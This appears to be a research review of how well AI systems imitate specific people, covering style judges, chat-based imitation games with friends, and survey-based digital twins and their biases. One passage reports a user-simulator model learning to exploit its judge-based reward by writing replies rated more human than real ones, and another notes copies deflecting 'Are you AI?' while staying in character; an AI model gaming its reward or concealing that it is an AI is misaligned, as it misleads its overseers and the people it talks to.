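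Many researchers ask a language model whether an imitation sounds like its target. Sawant compared this method with stylometry on the same 1,000 texts. The judge, GLM-4 32B, read ten of a blogger's posts, listed five traits of their style and checked each imitation for them. Its scores had almost no correlation with LUAR's (r = 0.01) or with a comparison of common function words (r = 0.07).

The judge was the less reliable of the two. It found 54% of the listed traits in imitations based on a written style profile, but only 43% in the bloggers' real posts. Writing a profile is nearly the same task as listing traits, so a model that follows the profile will produce the traits the judge checks for. When Sawant repeated the listing, the judge gave largely different traits. Cho and colleagues' judge similarly preferred some of Claude's imitations to the students' real texts.

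The wording of the task can also mislead a judge. When Sawant prompted the model with the first sentence of the real post, the judge attributed 50% of the texts to the target blogger, even though the model had no other information about that person. When the prompt was a neutral summary, the judge attributed 22% to the blogger.

Style embeddings are more accurate than language-model judges in some genres and less accurate in others. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested a style embedding and GPT-4o as a judge. Each was given the opening of a text and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a model. When GPT-4o had written the model's continuation, the embedding identified the human one in 82% of cases and the judge in 68%. On fiction, however, the judge scored 96% and the embedding 70%. On podcast transcripts the embedding was right every time,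 while the judge was right in only 33% of cases, well below chance. When a Llama model had written the continuation, their overall scores were about equal. The test measures only how well each method tells a person from a machine, which is easier than telling two similar writers apart.

GPT-4o is a weak judge by current standards. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI Author*, found that accuracy at recognising AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Without a list of candidates or samples to compare, Fable 5.2 could also name the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, and the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

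This ability depends on having seen the person's writing in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported no knowledge of. A current model may judge a prolific blogger's style very well but have no prior knowledge of Bridget's. To judge hers, it would have to compare writing samples, which Desai and colleagues did not test.

### Fine-tuning and human readers

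Nearly all the imitations so far came from prompting. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 well-known authors. Graduates of creative-writing programmes wrote rival imitations of up to 450 words. Readers chose which of two imitations, one human and one AI, was closer to the author's style, without knowing which was which.

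When the AI models were only prompted, the 28 readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human imitations. The reported odds ratio of 0.16 means they chose the AI imitations about 29% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned, these readers chose the AI imitations 74% of the time, and 516 other readers chose them 80% of the time. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the texts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

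This is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove much of the machine style that prompting leaves. It is weaker evidence of fidelity to the author, because readers compared the AI's writing only with another imitator's, not with unpublished work by the author. The training material was also far larger than most people's archives. Judging by the paper's prices, even the cheapest author's model used nearly a million tokens, or about 60,000 messages of 15 tokens each. But within the range tested, authors with more text were no easier to imitate, so a smaller archive might be enough.

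Results from a somewhat later model give little reason to expect prompting to work much better. *HyperStyler* (2026) asked people whether a text by someone else or a rewrite of it was closer to a target author's style. GPT-5.4's rewrites scored 0.47, while those of a system trained for style transfer scored 0.61. If these scores are the share of choices that went to the rewrite, people judged GPT-5.4's rewrites no closer to the target style than the originals.

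Stylometric results can also differ from people's own judgements of whether a text sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like them. The editing moved the texts towards each person's own style more than towards other people's. But when measured with LUAR, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people had written unaided. The participants rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than their unaided writing.

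## Judgement by people who know the target

Stylometry measures only style, but people who know the target can also judge a simulacrum's knowledge, attitudes and choices. Researchers have asked such people to judge copies built from years of private messages, and the results depend heavily on who the judges are and what they have to decide.

### Three minutes with a friend or a copy

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (*IMPersona*, 2025) made copies of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them. A participant chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a copy, then rated the other party from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and gave a reason. The researchers revealed the answer before the next chat. Each chat began with one of 120 prompts. Some were on general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others called for personal knowledge, such as a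 favourite holiday. A program delayed the copies' replies to match the target's typing speed.

The researchers made the best copies by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the target's message history with a LoRA adapter. Each training example paired a conversation so far with the person's real next reply. A full history gave about 13,000 examples on average, and they also tried subsets of 4,000 and 500. For comparison, they prompted three larger models with a single hand-picked chat of 15 to 38 messages.

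Most versions also had a three-level memory, with short memories of old conversations at the bottom, broader memories in the middle and general statements at the top. Like Smallville's reflections, the general statements were built on more specific entries. A statement about years of quiz competitions, for example, led down to memories of particular tournaments. During a chat, the program picked the relevant general statements, followed their links to the details, and passed up to seven memories to the model that played the person.

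The pass rate below is the share of chats in which the participant decided that the other party was human. The last two columns give average ratings on the seven-point scale.

| Version | Pass rate | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
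| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, full history, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, full history, simple search | 40.8% | 2.97 | 3.94 |
| Llama, full history, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| Real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Participants mistook the real person for an AI in about three in ten of their chats with that person. They had some reason to be suspicious, because only 285 of about 1,000 chats were with the real person, and they could notice this as the answers came in. The best copy was judged to be the real person in 44.4% of its chats, which should therefore be compared with the real person's 70.5% rather than with 100%. Someone who chatted with the real person and the best copy equally often would be right 63% of the time, the average of 70.5% and 55.6%. The same calculation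 gives 73% for the prompted Claude and 83% for GPT-4o. On Brunet's scale, where 1 means that judges can only guess, the best copy scores 0.74.

### What memory and training data added

Shi and colleagues say the three-level memory clearly improved overall performance. In their table, it raised the pass rate from 42.1% to 44.4%, but that difference is only about a third of its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. (A few of the rates don't quite match the sample sizes given. For example, 42.1% of the 93 chats without memory would be 39.2 chats.) The average rating on personal topics rose from 3.50 to 4.17, which is stronger evidence but still only about 1.7 standard errors. The rating on general topics fell slightly, perhaps because models forced remembered details into conversations where they did not belong, a problem the researchers observed. The three-level design also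 did not clearly beat a simple search of the short memories, which they tried in only 48 chats.

The paper also suggests that 500 training examples can be enough to exceed the best prompted model, but its table shows a near tie, at 25.4% and 25.0%. The result is also weak evidence about prompting in general, because the prompted models saw at most 38 messages as a sample of style, while the smallest training set contained about 300,000 tokens. All three prompted models also date from 2024. A fairer comparison would use a current model with hundreds of the target's messages in its prompt.

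Prompted models failed by writing polished, overexcited messages. Claude copied one target's abbreviations, including "ngl" and "tbh", but wrote so excitedly about a Christmas party that the participant recognised it as an AI. Fine-tuned models had a more natural tone, but they failed by changing the subject abruptly or reversing an opinion halfway through a chat.

Participants who asked about current events or their chat partner's surroundings consistently caught the copies. For instance, a question about the recent Super Bowl halftime show worked well during a chat about a party to watch American football. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character and deflected. The copies' lack of current information was a limit of the set-up, since a copy with web search and access to its target's location could answer many such questions. Shi and colleagues instead regard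 it as a basic limit of language models.

### The real person and an impostor in one chat

Participants in *IMPersona* talked to one party at a time and had to compare the conversation with their memory of the target. In the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues modelled on Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, the target and an impostor take part in the same chat. All three players know one another. The interrogator knows who the target is but sees the other two only as X and Y, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is the target. The target behaves naturally while the impostor tries to pass as the target. Meanwhile they plan something together, such as how to bring a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions that would immediately identify the target, such as what someone gave the interrogator for a birthday.

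The researchers first ran the game with people only. In 30 rounds among ten groups of three, the interrogator chose correctly 17 times. Random guessing would get 17 or more right 29% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the interrogators could recognise the target. The players said they knew each other well, and the interrogator earned $5 for each correct guess.

In interviews afterwards, the players described what they had gone by. Wellyanto and colleagues sorted the answers into 12 signals under three headings: writing style, personality and biographical facts. Most groups relied on four of the signals:

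- vocabulary and choice of words
- habits at the level of characters, such as typos, unusual spellings and emoji
- conscientiousness, such as being organised about the task
- extraversion

Players rarely mentioned values, demographic details or the speed of replies. The game's topics and rules kept out most biographical facts, so these probably matter more in ordinary life. The researchers did not check which signals went with correct guesses, so the list shows what people notice, which may differ from what would help them.

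### A copy made from 434,085 messages

For a second experiment, the team simulated the paper's lead author. His archive contained 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, from six services including Messenger, iMessage and Tinder. He had sent 39% of them, and the rest came from 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to this use. After each new message in the game, a program searched the archive and added the 50 most relevant passages to the prompt. The prompt also included his results on a 120-item personality test, his own notes on his writing style, and a 2,400-word autobiography. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the replies without fine-tuning.

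The style notes and autobiography seemed to fill gaps in the archive. The model treated "ok2", Indonesian slang that he uses, as a typo until the notes explained it, and his chats rarely mentioned basic facts about his life. Early versions also showed how much a person's manner depends on the listener. One that searched only his family's WhatsApp messages wrote polite, reserved replies, and one that searched only Tinder wrote aggressively flirtatious ones. The final system pooled all six services and did not adjust its manner to the relationship.

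Twenty of the author's friends played in pairs, without knowing that an AI would take part. In the first round, an AI copy of the author took his place, one friend imitated him, and the other friend had to say which of the two was really him. Seven of the ten interrogators chose the copy. In the last round, each friend chatted with both the author and his copy, and 13 of the 20 chose the author.

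### Why 7 of 10 and 13 of 20 settle nothing

Interrogators guessing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 in 34% of ten-round experiments, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 in 26% of twenty-round experiments. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the copy would have needed to win nine of ten rounds against the friends, and the author 15 of 20 against the copy.

The absence of a significant difference does not show that the copy equals the author either. The 95% confidence interval for the last round runs from 43% to 82%, so the copy could be beating the author slightly more often than not or losing four rounds in five. If friends really picked the author 65% of the time, a study with 20 rounds would detect this only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 85 rounds. Wellyanto and colleagues say that their samples can reveal only large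 effects, and they present the game as their main contribution.

The copy won 70% of rounds against friends and 35% against the author, but these results don't reliably place it between the two, because the rounds differed in other ways. The same people played both, in the same order, so by the last round they had already read the copy's messages, and half of them had spent a round imitating the author themselves. The author also had to keep up two chats at once in the last round, while a separate instance of the copy handled each one, and this distraction may have made the author easier to beat.

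### Overdoing the style

The copy's style was recognisable, but several friends found it exaggerated. One complained of too many emoji, and another repeatedly saw a laughing emoji followed by a sweating one. A third noticed that three messages opened with "Yo bruh" in the same format. The copy also used "let's gooooo" near the start of a chat, although the author usually keeps it for the end.

One cause may be that a list of someone's distinctive habits does not show how rarely they occur or at what point in a conversation.

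A related problem can arise in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to imitate individual users by rewarding it when a language-model judge identified its reply as the user's real one. In early runs, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The researchers then capped the reward so that the model gained nothing by going further.

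Exaggeration did not always reveal which was the author's copy. Of the seven friends who chose it over the author, five said they had relied on style. The copy also had faults in its behaviour. It did not respond when a friend called it incompetent, and the friend said the real author would have pushed back. It brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and it did not react when someone mentioned a trip to New Orleans that the author had been on. It tended to answer several messages at once with a kind of summary. The prompt told the model to stay on topic, which may partly explain the lack of disagreement. The prompt also forbade repetition, but this did little to prevent it.

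When asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. The other 14 had probably attributed the oddities to a person doing a poor impression, which the game had led them to expect.

### Friends and strangers judge differently

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, asked friends and strangers to judge the same replies. They built five copies of one volunteer on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 72,652 of the volunteer's private messages from about ten years. The copies and the volunteer answered 60 questions. Half were everyday chat, such as what news the person had seen recently, and half concerned opinions and preferences. Judges ranked the six replies to each question by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were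 strangers who had read only a basic profile covering work, education and demographic details.

The friends ranked the volunteer's real replies first more often than those of any copy, but the strangers significantly preferred the replies of one copy, which had a memory of the messages but no fine-tuning, to the real ones. The friends ranked that copy among the worst. If Guo and colleagues had asked only strangers, they would have concluded that one of the least faithful systems was better than the original.

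One question was whether the person preferred big cities or the slower life of smaller ones. The volunteer simply chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The copy that strangers tended to like also leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. This may sound thoughtful to a stranger, but a friend may know that the volunteer doesn't talk like that.

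Samples of the target's writing do not seem to enable strangers to recognise an imitation as well as people who know the target. Wang and colleagues showed 360 online participants a user's earlier messages or posts and asked which of two replies was that user's. Participants chose the imitation in 41% to 57% of cases, depending on the system and the source of the text. Against the strongest system, their accuracy was slightly below chance on chat messages and exactly at chance on Reddit comments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same kind of choice, was at least as accurate as the participants' majority vote in most conditions.

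An older experiment tested how well people with different degrees of familiarity with a public figure could tell his answers from a model's. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that, for each question, 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that also held four by the model. People without a background in philosophy did about as well as guessing, which would succeed 20% of the time. According to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), readers of philosophy blogs found the real answer 48% of the time, and experts on Dennett's work did only slightly better, at 51%.

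### Does closeness help?

*IMPersona* suggests that knowing how someone texts helps people spot an imitation more than being close to that person does. Participants who often texted the target were better at telling the person from the copy, while close friends and even siblings had trouble if they seldom exchanged messages with the target. Participants' experience with AI predicted their accuracy, but how close they said they were to the target did not. Bridget's colleague, who swaps shifts with her by text every week, might therefore be a better judge than a brother who only phones.

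In the human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the three closest groups had the most extreme results. Interrogators in the closest group were wrong in all three rounds, and those in the next two groups were right every time. Closeness could plausibly help both the interrogator and the impostor, since a close friend is a better judge and a better mimic. But with three rounds per group, about a quarter of the groups would get every round right or every round wrong by chance. The researchers also compared the impostor's closeness to the target with the interrogator's, but the correlation with success (−0.27) was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

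### Fine-tuning and retrieval in the eyes of friends

In Guo and colleagues' study, seven friends of one volunteer preferred copies that combined fine-tuning with retrieval of stored messages. In direct comparisons, the combination beat retrieval alone 69% of the time and fine-tuning alone 61% of the time. Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone 61% of the time. The significance tests treat these rankings as independent, although the same seven people made all of them about the same volunteer, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The ranking still fits *IMPersona*, where fine-tuning made the largest difference and memory helped mainly on personal topics.

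According to the paper, fine-tuning supplies the style and retrieval keeps opinions consistent. Its example only weakly supports the claim about retrieval. The fine-tuned copy's answer to a question about taste in films was mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval copy's was action and fantasy, and the combined copy's was mostly science fiction. At least one of these answers is a wrong or incomplete account of the volunteer's taste, and the example does not include the volunteer's own answer.

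Retrieval can also interfere with fine-tuning. *Panza* (2024) describes an email assistant that runs on the owner's computer and learns from the owner's sent mail. When its developers added old emails to the fine-tuned model's prompt, the model tended to reuse them, and its drafts kept the style but became less accurate in content. The developers solved this by also including retrieved emails during training, so that the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

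Guo and colleagues extended the message history given to their best copy one year at a time, starting with the most recent. Word overlap with the volunteer's replies rose until about eight years and then levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing the oldest messages. The researchers did not repeat this test with the friends.

### Confident and often wrong

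After each round of the all-human game, interrogators stated the probability that they had chosen the right player. They gave 80% on average but were right only 57% of the time. Those who had guessed correctly gave 86% on average, and those who had guessed wrongly still gave 72%. A friend's confidence is therefore only weak evidence that the friend is right.

Research on lie detection shows a similar weakness. A meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, summarised in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, found that people classify 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Most earlier work found confidence to be a poor guide to accuracy, though *Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex* did find a link. Warning people does not reliably help. Suspicion makes them less inclined to believe, but its effects on accuracy are mixed,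 according to *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*. Participants in *IMPersona*, who knew that AI was involved, rejected many copies but also 30% of the real people.

Some current models are more cautious about their own judgements. When Desai and colleagues had models identify who wrote public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 tended to understate its confidence, and only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of 80% or more. Recognising a friend in a chat is a different task, so these figures can't be compared directly with the interrogators' figures.

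### Checking the judges

When friends fail to spot a copy, the copy may be good, or the friends may be unable to tell anyone apart in that setting. A study can separate these explanations by including a copy that the judges should reject. In *IMPersona*, the prompted GPT-4o served this purpose. It passed in only 5.4% of chats, so the participants could evidently detect a bad imitation. The Personal Imitation Game had no such check. Its interrogators also did not reliably distinguish the target from a human friend, and they might have struggled with a much worse copy.

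*Panza* included a weak copy in a small test with emails from five authors. An acquaintance of each author saw five emails of each kind and marked the ones that looked computer-written.

| Source of the emails | Marked as suspicious |
|---|---|
| The author | 24% |
| Copy trained on most of the author's emails | 28% |
| Copy trained on 75 emails | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning | 64% |

The averages don't show how much the results varied from judge to judge. One judge marked all five emails from the better-trained copy, while the other four marked only 2 of 20. Because each author had only one judge, it is unclear whether that author was hard to imitate or the judge was unusually alert.

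A copy of somebody else is an equally useful control, because it tests whether a copy sounds like its target in particular. Neither *IMPersona* nor the *Individual Turing Test* included one, so a copy could do well there by texting like an ordinary person of the target's age. In another *Panza* test, people who knew two authors sorted emails from four models: a copy of each author, a copy of a stranger, and plain Llama. They identified the two authors' copies 64% of the time. For guessing, 50% is a better baseline than the 25% *Panza* uses, because a judge who has already spotted Llama and the stranger has only two names left. The judges mostly confused the two authors with each other, so they could tell that an email imitated someone they knew more easily than they could tell which person it was.

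Friends can also accept things that are false. One *IMPersona* participant gave 7 out of 7 to a copy that said it had skipped a huge number of classes and then said it had skipped none. Another copy said it had once bought an expensive camera and taken pictures of friends. The participant did not remember the target being interested in photography but still rated the copy 6 because of its style. People often learn new things about their friends and forget old ones, so an invented detail may not arouse suspicion. Researchers have to ask the target whether an answer is true.

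*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tested digital twins that talked with new people on their owners' behalf and then judged how much the owner would like them. The conversations helped to predict real liking, but making the twin sound like its owner made its judgements less accurate.

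## Digital twins tested across many studies

Instead of asking acquaintances, researchers can compare a copy's answers with the target's own. Park and colleagues did this with agents built from interviews with 1,052 people, but the transcripts are not public, so other researchers cannot rebuild those agents or try them on new questions. A team at Columbia University therefore collected a public dataset for building digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, and several later studies test twins built from it.

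### Five hundred answers per person

The team recruited 2,058 Americans online to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant spent nearly two and a half hours answering questions, spread over four waves in early 2025, and earned $37.

| Kind of question | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | age, income, political party |
| Personality | 279 | extraversion, empathy, anxiety |
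| Cognitive ability | 85 | numeracy, financial literacy |
| Economic preferences | 34 | how much money to share with someone else |
| Heuristics and biases | 48 | 16 well-known experiments on judgement |
| Pricing | 40 | whether to buy a product at a given price |

The fourth wave began two weeks after the third and repeated the 88 questions in the last two rows, to measure retest consistency.

To build a twin, a program writes out the person's record as text, listing each question, the answer options and the person's answer. It then adds a new question, and the model predicts how that person would answer. The full record of 500 answers is about 128,000 characters long and fits in the prompt, so the method needs neither retrieval nor fine-tuning.

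For the first test, the team left the 88 repeated questions out of the record and had GPT-4.1 mini predict the answers. Its accuracy was 71.7%, which is 88% of the 81.7% scored by people's own second answers. But random answers score 59.2%, or 72% of the same figure, so the twins' accuracy was only a little over halfway between random answers and people's retest consistency. The team tried twelve versions in all, including other models, instructions to reason first and a small amount of fine-tuning, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

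### Nineteen new studies

The first test didn't compare the twins with copies built from demographics alone, and its experiments were so well known that the model could have seen them in its training data. Peng and colleagues, whose team includes four of the six people who created the dataset, designed a harder test. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as misinformation, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and online privacy, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone would be to share a particular article. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, then answered the same questions.

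The table shows the average results. Accuracy measures how close the twins' answers are to the people's, and the correlation measures how well the twins rank people on each outcome.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

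The model without any personal data already achieved 88% of the twins' advantage over random answers. The 486 answers beyond demographics added 0.002 to accuracy, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did more for the correlation, although 0.197 is still low. If answers followed a normal distribution, twins with that correlation would put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time, and a coin would do so 50% of the time. (The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions.)

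The twins were not much better at estimating averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, so asking eight to ten people would give about as accurate an estimate. The correlations were higher for outcomes about personality, cognitive skills and people's interactions with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where people want to look good.

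### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues made no prediction about how the twins would fail. They looked for patterns afterwards and describe five, which they call distortions.

Twins differ from one another less than people do, which the paper calls insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's. On average, a twin's answer was also closer to the answer the model gave without personal data (a difference of 0.175 of the scale's range) than to its own person's answer (0.252). In an extreme case from the first test of Twin-2K-500, people were divided between a safer and a riskier lottery, but every twin chose the safer one.

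Stereotyping means that a twin relies too heavily on the person's demographic group. The twins' answers differed by only 0.132 of the range from those of twins built from demographics alone. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release for the version in *Science Advances*, gives the example of answering as an average woman rather than as a particular woman. Similarly, Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

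These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because even an ideal forecaster would produce the same pattern. If a record predicts an answer with a correlation of 0.2, the forecasts with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. These forecasts cluster near the average, far from many individuals' answers. Predictions based on 500 answers and on 14 demographic answers were almost equally accurate, which is stronger evidence, though it could also mean that the other answers contained little useful information. The missing variation still matters for simulating a population.

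Representation bias means that some people get better twins than others. The researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance. Part of the advantage for moderates may be an artefact. If they choose the middle of a scale more often, a twin that rarely gives extreme answers will come close to their answers anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that errors in Pew's test were especially common for Republicans and Black adults.

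The fourth distortion is ideological bias. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They also accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. In the first test of Twin-2K-500, about 45% of the people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

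Finally, twins tend to be too knowledgeable and too rational. They showed perfect knowledge on questions with right answers. In the first test, 98.8% of them knew that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations, so a misleading number in the question had no effect on them. They also did not reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. Testing twins on famous experiments can hide this problem. Twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. The model had probably learned the published result in training, so reproducing it is poor evidence that a twin makes decisions as people do.

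### How twins can be accurate and still fail to tell people apart

In this invented example, five people rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Each cell gives the person's rating followed by the twin's.

| Statement | Ann | Bo | Cy | Di | Ed | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I try to be honest | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | −0.25 |
| I enjoy queueing | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −0.25 |
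| I like trying new food | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | −0.25 |
| I keep up with old friends | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 0.61 |
| **Correlation across statements** | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | |

The twins get 13 of the 20 ratings exactly right and miss the others by one point, for an accuracy of 0.91. The correlations in the bottom row are also high, because nearly everyone values honesty and dislikes queueing, and the model can predict this without any personal data. But the correlations in the last column average about zero. Someone who used the twins to find out who likes new food most would pick Di, when the answer is Cy.

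The full record can also make the twins much better at ranking people without bringing their answers much closer to people's actual answers. For one of the 164 outcomes, how much people felt they lacked control, it raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### Why interview-based agents seemed to do better

Park and colleagues reported better results for their interview-based agents. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated its correlations across questions for each person, as in the bottom row of the table, while they calculated theirs across people for each question, as in the last column. Both results can be correct for the same set of twins. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran the original Twin-2K-500 tasks on six other models. Correlations across people were mostly below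 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance, but correlations within each person were medium to large.

This can explain why the interview study reported higher correlations, but not why personal data helped more there. Park and colleagues' agents reached 86% of retest consistency when built from interviews and surveys and 74% when built from demographics alone. In the 19 new studies, the same kind of comparison showed almost no gain in accuracy.

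The tasks are probably a large part of the reason. Park and colleagues' agents answered the General Social Survey, which covers settled attitudes that may well come up in a long interview, whereas many of the new studies tested reactions to something unfamiliar. HugAgent, a benchmark from MIT and other institutions, compared the two kinds of task with the same 54 people. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), models given a person's interview inferred current beliefs with up to 77.6% accuracy, but predicted answers in new hypothetical situations with at most 68.6%. The participants' own answers were 85.7% consistent after two weeks. On health care, GPT-4o was right about whether a new situation would change someone's view only 49.4% of the time, though when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time.

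The inputs also differ, and their relevance seems to matter more than their quantity. Five hundred survey answers could show that Bridget is conscientious without revealing what she thinks of hiring software. To check how much information their record contained, Peng and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model for each outcome, using the record and up to 650 participants' real answers. The correlation stayed below 0.29, so the record seems to contain little information about these outcomes, whatever method is used. In HugAgent, by contrast, interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, but longer interviews did not reliably help. One model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interview went on.

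Digital twins do better when their records cover the same subject as the new question. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) built agents from about 175 answers each to a European survey on health, ageing and retirement, then asked them about attitudes to money. The variation in their answers was closer to that among real people than it was for agents given seven demographic facts. The researchers also repeated an earlier American study with agents built from a US survey. Only agents with the longer record reproduced its finding that risk tolerance, financial knowledge and attention to the future affect savings in combination, but they still answered questions with a right answer correctly more often than real people do.

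The scoring may also account for some of the difference. A distance measure gives a near miss almost full credit, so a cautious, middling answer scores well for everybody and personal data has less room to improve the score. People's own inconsistency also lowers the correlation, and the figure of 0.197 isn't adjusted for it. The choice of model probably matters least, since Peng and colleagues got similar results with several. Settling the question would require testing interview-based agents on the same 164 outcomes.

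### Do the answers fit together as people's do?

A personality test can combine answers to several questions into one score when those answers correlate. For example, people who call themselves talkative usually also call themselves outgoing, so both answers can count toward a score for extraversion. Researchers who want to use digital twins' scores in place of people's need the twins' answers to correlate in the same way.

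Zhang and Ma tested this on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, with four models. They first checked whether the questions form the same five groups in twins as in people, a condition called configural invariance. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, reproduced the five groups in the Twin-2K-500 data no matter how much personal information it received. The other models did so only with some inputs. A stricter condition, metric invariance, requires each question to be tied to its trait about as strongly in twins as in people. No model fully met it, and in the Twin-2K-500 data more than half of the questions differed significantly. A twin and a person can therefore have the same openness score even though the questions behind it relate to one another differently.

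Prompts with only the answers relevant to the Big Five personality traits worked nearly as well as prompts with the full record, and far better than prompts with demographics. Using some human data to correct the twins' answers statistically removed most of the average differences between twins and people, but hardly improved the correlations across people. Forcing the twins' answers to match the overall distribution of the people's answers made those correlations worse.

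The study also compared written answers in English and Chinese. In English, a fuller record brought the content closer to what people wrote, but made the style only slightly closer. People mentioned specific names, places and dates more often than any twin did, and the length of their answers varied more.

### Can twins reduce the number of respondents?

A twin that is wrong about individuals could still save money if it allowed researchers to survey fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, call this statistical substitutability. They use an established method that combines n human answers with the answers of N further twins whose counterparts nobody has surveyed:

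estimate = λ · (average answer of the N twins) + average over the n people of (person's answer − λ · twin's answer)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The second part corrects the twins' average error, so it does no harm if every twin answers two points too high. If the twins contain no useful information, λ should be 0, which leaves the ordinary human average. The greatest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate is

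ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between people and their twins. With a correlation of 0.2 and an unlimited supply of twins, this is 4%. A study that needed 1,000 people could then manage with 960.

For an experiment with two conditions, ρ has to be the correlation within each condition. Otherwise it could be high just because people and twins react to the conditions in the same way on average. In the framing experiment, for example, people's choices depend on whether the wording stresses gains or losses. This effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, but the correlation within conditions was 0.003. The twins reproduced the average effect but did not predict which individuals would differ from the average.

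Across 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, which would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, and in that experiment the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues then simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of the participants they needed. The twins would need a correlation of about 0.32 to make up for the missing 10%, and they failed to do so in all 500 simulated runs of every experiment at its real sample size.

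A second test concerned how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, where knowing someone's party should help the twins predict their answers. Correlations were higher than in most of the 12 experiments, but the largest reduction in variance was only 6.9%.

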